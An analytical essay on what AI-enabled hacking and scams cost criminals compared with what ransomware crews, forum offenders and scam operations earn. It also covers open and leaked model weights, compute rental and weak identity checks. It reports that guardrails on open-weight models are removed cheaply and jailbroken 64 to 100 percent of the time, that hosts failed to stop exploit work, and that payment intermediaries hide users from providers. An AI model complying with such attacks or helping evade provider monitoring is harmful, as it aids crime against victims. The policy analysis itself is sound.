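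Even where more spending keeps finding flaws, a defender does not have to outspend every attacker. An attacker who wants money will stop looking when the search costs more than the flaw is worth. If breaking into a system would bring in $20,000 in total, the defender has done enough once finding a way in costs more than that on average. Breunig comes close to this point, writing that the market value of an exploit determines the cost. The defender also has to fix the flaws it finds.

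Defenders can share the cost of security reviews. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that this makes open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, more valuable, because one review benefits everyone who uses it. A company that writes its own replacement has to pay for the whole review itself. But Breunig adds that a flaw in widely used software is also worth more to attackers, who will spend more to find it.

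### How fast the price is falling

An attack that is too expensive today may soon become affordable. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. The rate varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold in the cost of a correct answer on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

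AISI's prices suggest that hacking is getting cheaper at a similar pace. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and performed about as well on the narrow exercises. On the exercises that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. At that rate, the price would fall about 15-fold in a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheaper still, at 28 cents compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. But tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, and the price of a harder attack may fall more slowly.

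If costs fell 13-fold a year, an attempt that costs $425 would cost about $33 a year later. Even Breunig's $12,500 would fall below the hypothetical gang's $6,000 limit in three or four months.

The smart-contract search would gain more, because nearly all its revenue went to compute. At the same rate, the cost of finding each flaw would drop from $1,738 to about $134 in a year, and a thief who found the same flaws would keep more than $1,700 from each instead of $109. But other people would also be searching at the lower price. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

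## What criminals earn and what they could afford

The evidence on criminal income covers three groups with very different budgets: individuals who trade on forums, organised ransomware crews, and scam operations that run like large companies. A $425 attempt to break into a network is a trivial expense for a gang that collects millions in ransoms, but it is more than half of the average offender's total demonstrated earnings in one study of hacking forums.

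Three examples help show what criminals could afford. A chatbot subscription at about $20 a month costs about $240 a year. If a crew made 200 attempts a year, like the hypothetical ransomware gang described earlier, AI-run intrusions at $425 per attempt would cost it $85,000. Training a frontier model costs roughly $500 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about that much on the final training runs of all the models it released in 2024. A single run cost less, but frontier runs have probably become more expensive since.

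### Small earnings on the forums

*Measuring eWhoring* (Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues, 2019) has the most detailed figures on low-level earnings. It covers a fraud in which offenders sell sexual images while pretending to be the person pictured. Offenders post screenshots of their payments on forums to show how much they have made. The researchers collected 1,868 of these screenshots from 661 people. The payments totaled about $511,000, or $774 per person. The 50 highest earners made more than half of that, and the other 611 averaged about $370 each.

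These figures could be too high or too low, because some offenders may have faked their screenshots and others probably showed only part of their income. One person who posted 46 images reported $18,097 over 22 months, or a little over $800 a month.

A poll on Verified, a Russian-language forum, points to somewhat higher earnings. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cyber-Criminals 'Get in the Game'* reports that in February 2020 a user asked members about their criminal income over the previous two years. The most common answers, which nobody checked, were totals below $12,000, or under $500 a month, and "more than $21,500" came second.

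Researchers quoted by Krebs on Security (2020) compare this kind of cybercrime to low-level work in drug gangs, where people do tedious jobs for small sums in the hope of becoming major players. A few do much better. University of Cambridge researchers found that a small group of "power-users" made a large share of the trades on HackForums, a large hacking forum. They estimated that trades there totaled at least $6 million, but that is turnover, and much of the money may have gone to the same people several times.

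People with scarce skills can ask for a regular wage. Kaspersky's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) analysed 2,225 job adverts and résumés from criminal forums. Developers expected about $2,000 a month, penetration testers (who break into networks) $4,000, and reverse engineers (who take software apart to see how it works) more than $5,000. Their actual pay may have been lower.

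### Ransomware crews

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The best evidence of what a ransomware crew spends comes from 20 months of internal chats from Conti, one of the largest crews, which a Ukrainian researcher leaked in February 2022. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) found 666 Bitcoin addresses in the chats and used the surrounding messages to work out what each was for. They then checked the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger, to see how much money each address had received.

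Conti's traced expenses came to $31.2 million, or about $1.6 million a month, and most of that was salaries. One manager listed a team of 81 people who cost $146,294 a month, about $1,800 each. Conti also spent $3.8 million on reimbursements for tools and services, an average of $190,000 a month. A campaign of 200 AI-run intrusions a year would cost about $7,100 a month, roughly as much as four people on that manager's team.

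The estimate of Conti's income is less certain. Few ransom payments appeared in the leaked chats, so Gray and colleagues searched for others. Conti often shared ransoms with affiliates, outsiders who used its software to break into networks. The researchers therefore looked for payments that were immediately split in round percentages and whose money later reached an address in the leak. This brought the total income they could trace to $77.9 million. But only 17 of the 32 known Conti payments they examined showed such a split, so the search probably missed many others.

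The most common split left Conti with 20 percent. If it had kept that share of every payment, it would have received about $16 million of the $77.9 million traced, and that $16 million is half of what it spent. Money left over from Ryuk, an earlier ransomware operation by the same people, may have covered part of the gap, but the traced income is probably also too low. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put Conti's proceeds at $180 million in 2021 alone.

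Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, show how large errors in estimates of criminal revenue can be. They first estimated that DeadBolt, a ransomware that attacks storage devices, had collected $63,000, based on payment addresses recorded by two internet scanning services. They then found nearly all the payments, because DeadBolt's operators released each paying victim's decryption key on the blockchain. These payments totaled $2.47 million, 39 times the first estimate. Other methods overestimate revenue. If a criminal collects money through an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, a careless count can include the money of thousands of the exchange's other customers.

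FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) adds up the payments that banks and other financial firms reported to the US Treasury. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, had the highest total, at about $395 million over the three years, or $132 million a year. Phobos had a total of about $13 million from 202 incidents. Each total covers everyone who used the software, including affiliates. The totals leave out unreported payments and include some that were attempted but never completed.

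For 2024, FinCEN counted about $734 million in ransomware payments reported through its system, with a median of $155,257. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis first counted $813 million for that year and later raised its count to $892 million, with a median of $12,738. FinCEN's median is probably higher because American financial firms see more of the large payments. For 2025, Chainalysis has found about $820 million so far and expects the total to reach $900 million.

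### Scam operations

Scams bring in far more than ransomware, but estimates of scam revenue vary even more widely. Chainalysis adds up the cryptocurrency sent to addresses it has linked to scams. It found at least $14 billion for 2025 and projected that the total could exceed $17 billion, according to an account carried by Asia Times. The projection assumes that the company will keep finding more addresses, as in earlier years, when its estimates grew by an average of 24 percent between reports. This method misses money that victims send by bank transfer if it is never converted into traceable cryptocurrency.

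UN Geneva (2026) puts the scam industry's annual revenue at about $64 billion worldwide, of which $43.8 billion comes from the Mekong region. It estimates that at least 300,000 people work in Southeast Asian scam operations, and warns that exact profits are hard to calculate. The Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) reports the highest figure, $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, but this is the amount victims lost, and the scammers keep less.

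An earlier UN estimate, reported by Euronews (2025), put the annual profits of hundreds of large scam centres at just under $40 billion. If the $43.8 billion in revenue came from the same centres, their total costs would be less than a tenth of revenue. But money launderers alone keep about 20 percent on average, according to Kaspersky, so the profit figure is probably too high or the revenue figure too low.

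Estimates for single operations are more useful for judging what an operation could afford. Sophos' *Sour Grapes* describes a Cambodia-based ring, one of hundreds like it, that took more than $3 million in cryptocurrency in five months. At the other extreme, US prosecutors claimed that Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, ran at least ten scam compounds and at one point earned up to $30 million a day, according to Caixin Global's *Six things to know about the fall of Cambodia’s cybercrime kingpin* (2026). That figure is an alleged peak, so it is a poor guide to what the group earned on an ordinary day.

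### The budgets beside the bills

The table shows how long each offender would take to bring in enough money to pay each bill, if they spent it on nothing else. It treats the $774 from the forum study as a year's earnings, although some people earned it over a longer period. The second row uses the top of the most common range in the Verified poll. Conti's row uses what the group spent, because its income is so uncertain.

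| Offender | Money per year | Subscription for a year ($240) | 200 intrusion attempts ($85,000) | Training run ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forum offender in the 2019 study | $774 | 4 months | 110 years | 646,000 years |
| Forum member in the 2020 poll | $6,000 | 15 days | 14 years | 83,000 years |
| Cambodia-based scam ring | $7.2 million | 18 minutes | 4 days | 69 years |
| Conti (spending) | $18.7 million | 7 minutes | 40 hours | 27 years |
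| ALPHV, including affiliates | $132 million | 1 minute | 6 hours | 4 years |
| Prince Group at its alleged peak | $11 billion | 1 second | 4 minutes | 17 days |

Almost anyone can afford a basic subscription, but a plan for heavy users, at around $200 a month, would cost three times the average earnings in the forum study.

The organised groups could afford the intrusion campaign but the average forum offender could not, and large errors in the estimates would not change this. If the forum study missed nine-tenths of people's earnings, the average offender would still need 11 years to pay for the campaign. If each attempt cost ten times as much, Conti could still pay for the whole year's attempts with what it usually spends in 17 days.

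Even a single attempt, rather than 200, is a gamble for a forum offender. The $425 covers an attack that starts inside the network, and access to a victim costs another $439 on average, according to The Record. The combined $864 is more than the average offender in the forum study had earned in total. For an established crew, one ransom at FinCEN's 2024 median would pay for about 365 attempts at $425 each.

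### Why training stays out of reach

A $500 million training run would cost more than half of what all the world's ransomware crews took in 2025. No crew controls close to that much money, and most of what a crew collects goes to affiliates, staff and launderers. ALPHV and its affiliates together received less than $500 million in three years.

The final run is also only part of the cost, because a developer has to pay for experiments and failures first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total bill for research and development compute in 2024 was ten times as large. A criminal group would also need specialist staff and thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, and would have to keep the chips running for months without the authorities noticing.

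Prince Group is the only possible exception in the table, if the prosecutors' figure is right and its earnings stayed at their peak. But even a group that rich would need a reason to train its own model, and romance scams don't require a frontier model. It would also have to earn back the $500 million before cheaper models caught up, and consumer hardware can already run models that match the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

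The cost of training limits who can build a frontier model, but most criminals can ignore it because they can use a model that someone else has already paid to train. A developer that spends $500 million on training a model can recover the money from 25 million monthly subscriptions at $20 each, not counting the cost of running the model. A criminal who buys one of those subscriptions pays $20 for a month's use of the same model as every other subscriber.

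### Models that money cannot buy

Developers do not sell every model to the public, though. Anthropic, for example, gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. A ransomware crew could easily have afforded the estimated $425 for an attempt, but it could not have become a customer without Anthropic's permission, no matter how much money it had.

Withholding a model can stop groups that no realistic price would deter, but the protection may not last long. Publicly available models had completed the simulated network attack by July, so on that test withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about three months. Developers may be holding back stronger models than these, which would keep some abilities from criminals for longer.

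Withholding a model also depends on the developer keeping it secure. Someone who stole an account at one of the selected organisations, or a copy of the weights, would gain access to the model without paying to train it.

### Whether rich groups have a reason to pay

A crew that can afford AI-run intrusions may not want them, because cheap older methods still work. Criminals called initial access brokers break into companies and sell the access to others. The Record, citing the security company Darkweb IQ, reports that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, as the market filled with cheap but often limited access. Chainalysis traced only about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, less than 2 percent of what it traced in ransoms. It has not identified every broker, but even if the true figure were several times higher, free access would save the crews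 little compared with what they collect in ransoms.

Skilled labour is cheap too. The $4,000 a month that penetration testers expect is $25 an hour for a 160-hour month. An expert might need 20 hours for the simulated attack, which would cost $500, still less than the estimated $700 to $1,400 for a success with Mythos Preview.

The objection is right about many crews today, so expensive compute would not protect their victims, because these crews would keep using people. But the advantage of using people is small. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, a success with AI would cost about $54 to $108, and the expert would have to work for a few dollars an hour to compete.

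The older methods may also be becoming less profitable. Claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50 percent in 2025, but total payments hardly changed, and the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28 percent. The median payment recorded by Chainalysis rose to $59,565 as more gangs targeted larger victims. Larger companies tend to have better defences, which could give gangs more reason to pay for a stronger tool.

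Some scam operations already buy AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports Chainalysis's finding that scams with payments to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for the rest. AI may not have caused the difference, because larger operations can more easily afford it and have more use for it. But if AI caused even a tenth of the difference, it brought in about $250,000 per operation, enough to pay for a thousand subscriptions for a year.

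## Open and leaked model weights

A ransomware crew with a copy of a model's weights could use the model even if its developer refused to sell them access. The crew could get the weights through a leak or theft, or download an open-weight model instead. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier at hacking.

### What changes for someone who has the weights

People who download a model pay nothing towards its training, but subscribers pay only a tiny share of that cost anyway. The developer's loss of control matters more. According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor every user, block requests, ban people or withdraw the model, because copies may be running on private machines. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the guardrails cheaply, for about $1,200 in the case of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (Vonk,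 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*).

Those guardrails were weak to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's guardrails 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but other testers have also met little resistance from open-weight models.

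Weak or missing guardrails save the offender labour and may raise the chance of success, but the offender still has to pay for computing power. That means buying processors, renting them, or paying a host, which is a company that runs the model on its own processors and charges by the token. Once a model's weights are public, many companies can host it, so an offender banned by one can try another.

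The computing power for an attack can be expensive. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded against all six releases tested, using about $1,000 of compute for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The safeguards of the companies hosting the model, including its developer, Z.ai, did not stop the work.

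But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six successes. An offender who did the groundwork once and reused it for a hundred attacks would pay about $2,000 per attack. The same team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser and never broke in. A crew like Conti could absorb that loss, since it spent almost twice as much every month on tools and services.

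### The LLaMA and miqu leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Training the largest version had taken about a million GPU-hours, which would cost around $2 million at $2 an hour, and anyone could now download it for free. Within days, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. That July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

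The other well-known case came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The model was an older prototype that Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. The leaked copy was compressed, which made it easier to run at home.

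Meta and Mistral had each given copies of their weights to outsiders, and in each case somebody passed a copy on. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. A developer that keeps its weights on its own machines avoids this kind of leak, but the weights could still be stolen.

These are still the best-known leaks of language models. It is harder to establish whether anyone stole a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, because a thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might not notice. But theft is not needed to explain the hacking ability that criminals can now download, because developers chose to publish all the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 tests.

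### Why published models matter more than leaked ones

Leaked models become outdated. The miqu model was already out of date when it leaked, and the people who downloaded it received no later versions. Lawful publishers keep replacing their models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights in July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. Published models are also easier to use, because legitimate companies host them and programmers write software for them. Few companies would openly host stolen weights, so a thief would probably have to find the hardware to run them.

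Stealing weights would matter most for models that developers withhold. Someone who stole the weights of a model as strong as Mythos Preview would not have to wait for a similar open-weight model. Criminals can get most of the benefit of other models legally.

Publishers have started to take some precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Moonshot went further and reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This reduction could last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who wanted the ability back might have to pay for more training. It is unclear how much ability Moonshot removed. Ament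 and colleagues read the early test results as a sign that K3.1 Pro might still be better than GLM-5.3 at attacking browsers.

Releasing weights openly also helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

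### How much memory a model needs

For large models, memory is what makes private use expensive. The calculation is

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

Each weight takes two bytes, or half a byte when compressed. Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model has processed, so it does not have to recalculate them for each new token. A common rule of thumb is that working memory takes a fifth as much space as the weights, although long texts can need more. Phi-4, the Microsoft model with about 15 billion weights, uses roughly 3 gigabytes of working memory for a text of 16,000 tokens.

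The table applies the rule to Phi-4 and two much larger models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's size as 700 billion parameters (weights). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. A "server" here has eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total.

| Model | Bytes per weight | Weights alone | With working memory | Machine needed |
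|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (15 billion) | 2 | 30 GB | 36 GB | Workstation GPU with 48 GB |
| Phi-4, compressed | 0.5 | 7.5 GB | 9 GB | Gaming card with 12 GB |
| GLM-5.3 (700 billion) | 2 | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | Two servers |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | 0.5 | 350 GB | 420 GB | Half a server, or a desktop with 512 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (3 trillion) | 2 | 6,000 GB | 7,200 GB | Seven servers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed | 0.5 | 1,500 GB | 1,800 GB | Two servers |

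Memory also affects speed, because a computer normally has to read all of a small model's weights from memory to produce each token. A fast gaming card reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about 130 tokens a second with the compressed Phi-4, which takes up 7.5 gigabytes. At that speed, someone who already owns the card could generate 10,000 letters of 300 words in a little over eight hours and spend less than a dollar on electricity.

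Many very large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights must still be in memory. If a 700-billion-weight model used 40 billion weights per token, with each weight compressed to four bits, a desktop that reads memory at 800 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 40 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a conversation with one person. An agent working through tens of millions of tokens could take days, and its owner could run only a few attempts at a time.

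An eight-GPU server avoids that delay, but it cost roughly $300,000 in 2025. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with a hosted copy of GLM-5.2, so $300,000 would pay for about 6,500 attempts. A gang making 200 attempts a year would take more than 30 years to make that many, so buying the server makes little sense as a way to save money on compute. A gang might still buy one for privacy, or because it has enough other work to keep the server busy.

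### How far open models trail at hacking

Testers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this in July with 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

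The gap was wider on AISI's longer simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. On one of these attacks, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI estimated the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

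CAISI, a US government body, tested GLM-5.2 and found it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

These results did not show whether open-weight models could match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had closed the gap, but the joint tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest that this was premature. CAISI and AISI found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, the leading models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

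GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. According to Vonk's account of Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Differences this small could be due to chance. Mythos Preview had been out for only four to five months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so Uren may have been early by about two months. By then, however, the best closed models had probably improved. The leading American models succeeded nearly 50 percent of the time in the July tests, compared with 12 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, although the two sets of tests may have used different budgets and methods.

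Other testers found that GLM-5.3 had a longer lag behind closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares them on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines several tests. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

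| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Anthropic, exploits | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4–5 months |
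| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Closed frontier 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Irregular, multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025), roughly | About 8 months |

Test results vary too widely to show that the gap is still shrinking. It is also unclear whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI put the general gap at an average of four months from January 2026, which would mean they do, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. In May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall.

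Some tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot use in training. In some of Irregular's other tests of GLM-5.3, researchers planted flaws in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it memorized in training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear how much memorization distorts the gap.

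The practical gap for a criminal may be smaller than the measured one. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An offender who keeps running into refusals and bans might achieve more with a slightly weaker model that complies with every request.

Compute also gets cheaper during the 4 to 7 months that open-weight models take to match closed ones. If the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, an attack that cost $425 with a new closed model would then cost roughly $95 to $180 with an open-weight model of the same ability. Defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

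### Why many offenders still use hosted models

To run a model privately, a user has to download a version that fits the machine, set up the software and keep it working. The security company F5 warns that users who run Chinese open-weight models themselves also have to secure them, which can be a significant barrier. In July 2026, Aaron Walton of Expel gave a similar explanation for why hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT. Forum users also complain about offline models.

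Offenders with limited hardware have to choose between a more capable model and privacy. A gaming graphics card can run a small model without a provider monitoring its use, and a small model is good enough for many scam messages. An offender who wants to use GLM-5.3 for a network attack needs either hundreds of gigabytes of memory or a hosting service. The host can keep records, respond to complaints and close the account, which restores some of the monitoring that open weights were supposed to remove.

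Organised crews can pay to avoid this. A $300,000 server would cost less than Conti spent on tools and services in two months, and a developer to run it might expect about $2,000 a month. The average offender in the 2019 forum study had shown earnings of $774, not enough to buy a top gaming card.

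## Rented processors, free tiers and weak identity checks

An offender who cannot afford a server can rent one from a cloud company, which charges by the hour. Eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, slightly older data-centre chips that are still widely used, rented for about $22 an hour in October 2026. At that rate, a weekend would cost about $1,050, and the $300,000 price of an eight-GPU server would pay for about 19 months of continuous rental.

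Renting removes most of the up-front cost, but criminals still pay for computing time on every attempt. The average offender in the 2019 forum study had earned $774, enough to rent such a server for 35 hours. Conti's monthly spending on tools and services would have kept almost twelve of them running around the clock.

### Prices at large clouds and small providers

Some sellers charge several times as much as others for the same chip. In June 2026, GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) listed an H100 at about $7 an hour from Amazon, $11 from Google and $12 from Microsoft, compared with about $2 from the cheapest smaller providers. The large clouds rent out H100s in whole machines of eight and include other hardware and support in the price. By October, Amazon was charging $5.97 an hour per GPU for time booked and paid for in advance, according to an update of IntuitionLabs'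 *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) reports that interruptible rentals, which the provider can take back at any time, can cost less than $2 an hour.

Advertised prices overstate what many customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, compared with a transaction price of $2.74 in an index of specialist GPU clouds. Most GPU rental is under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and longer contracts typically require a quarter of the money up front. A criminal who wants a server for a few days without answering many questions will probably pay the advertised rate.

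These differences hardly matter for a small job. At the speed Czybik and colleagues measured, generating 10,000 tailored phishing emails takes 125 hours on one GPU. That costs about $340 at $2.74 an hour and about $1,540 at Microsoft's June price. Under the assumptions used earlier for phishing, tailoring brought in an extra $4,000, so it would be profitable at either price.

### How rents fell and then rose

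The price of renting an H100 fell steeply before 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average of $6.62 an hour for the second half of 2023, $3.60 for early 2025 and $2.79 for July 2025. The average then stayed close to $2.80 until March 2026, even though contract prices were rising. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

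Rising memory prices were part of the cause. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory chip were about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra memory cost them, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned plans for new machines. Demand was also growing as more people used AI agents and generated images and video.

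For people who rent by the hour with no commitment, this shortage mainly meant that they couldn't find machines. Providers seldom change their posted hourly prices, so they run out of GPUs before they raise the price. SemiAnalysis marked hourly H100 rental as sold out from February to April 2026. When its staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none, and some large providers had stopped renting out single servers. That would have been an obstacle for an offender who wanted one server for a weekend, but it may not have lasted long, since GPUPriceBook was listing hourly H100s at around $2 by June.

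Rents for the B200, a newer and faster chip, rose much more. The investor Tunguz, using an index from the data company Ornn, reported an increase from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. In December, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reported that rents had risen over three months from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November, which fits a small dip that Ornn saw after the United States restricted Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips. Ornn called the dip a one-time fall, and it did not undo the autumn's increase.

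### The cost of a million tokens

Whether renting saves money depends mostly on how much the renter uses the machine. For example, GLM-5.3 needs about 420 gigabytes of memory when compressed, so it fits on eight H100s. Together these have 640 gigabytes and rent for $21.92 an hour at the October transaction price.

The investor newsletter temple8capital, in *The Architecture of the Future*, gives a speed of about 3,000 tokens a second for an H100 running a large language model. If GLM-5.3 ran at that speed on all eight chips, the server would produce 24,000 tokens a second, or 86.4 million an hour. The cost is then

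cost per million tokens = hourly rent / (millions of tokens per hour at full speed × share of capacity used)

| Use of the server | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | 86.4 million | $0.25 |
| 5 percent of capacity | 4.3 million | $5.07 |
| One agent writing 50 tokens a second | 180,000 | $122 |

The speed is a rough figure, and a model as large as GLM-5.3 may well run slower. At half the speed, the first two costs would double.

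A server reaches full speed only when it works on many requests at once, because it can then apply each model weight it reads from memory to several requests. A company that hosts a model can fill its servers with requests from thousands of customers, but a lone user can't and so pays for idle capacity.

At 5 percent use, the rented server costs about as much per token as SemiAnalysis staff paid for hosted models, an average of around $5 per million tokens during one week in early 2026. Hosted models have become cheaper since. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of hosted models, weighted by use, fell 39 percent in one month while GPU rents rose.

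Comparing the cost of whole jobs is fairer than comparing token prices, because hosts charge less for text the model has already processed. AISI's simulated network attack cost $46 per attempt with a hosted copy of GLM-5.2. Suppose such an attempt uses 100 million tokens, of which only one million are new text. At 50 tokens a second, including waits for commands to finish, the agent would need 5.6 hours. Renting the server for that long would cost $122, about 2.7 times the hosted price.

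Running three attempts at once would bring the rent down to about $41 per attempt, slightly less than the hosted price. A crew with a steady queue of work could therefore save money by renting. An offender with one job this week and another next month would pay more by renting and have to set up the model each time, but might still do it for privacy.

Faster chips widen the gap in cost per token between users who keep them busy and users who often leave them idle. By temple8capital's figures, a B200 produces about 12,300 tokens a second. At December rents, that comes to 15 to 20 cents per million tokens if the chip is always busy. But renting eight B200s costs $53 to $71 an hour, so each idle hour costs two to three times as much as with H100s.

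### Identity checks and the payment trail

*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026), a study for the security company Intezer, found that some hosted-model services required no account, many required only an email address, and one also verified a phone number. Paying customers reveal more about their identity, because a bank card leaves a record that investigators can follow.

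Large clouds often add another kind of check for GPUs. A new customer may have no allowance for the most powerful chips at first and have to request one, which gives the company a chance to check who is asking. Privately negotiated contracts involve more scrutiny, because a provider that reserves a server for a year wants to know whether the customer can pay.

Intermediaries make it harder to identify AI users through their payments. Some accept cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities, then use ordinary money to fund an account with an AI company. The company gets paid but cannot tell who is using the account. Fishbein writes that a banned account is cheap to replace.

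Investigators can sometimes follow the trail further. An intermediary may keep its own records, and many cryptocurrency payments can be traced, as Gray and colleagues traced Conti's. But few investigators would have time to do this for a small fraud.

### Free allowances

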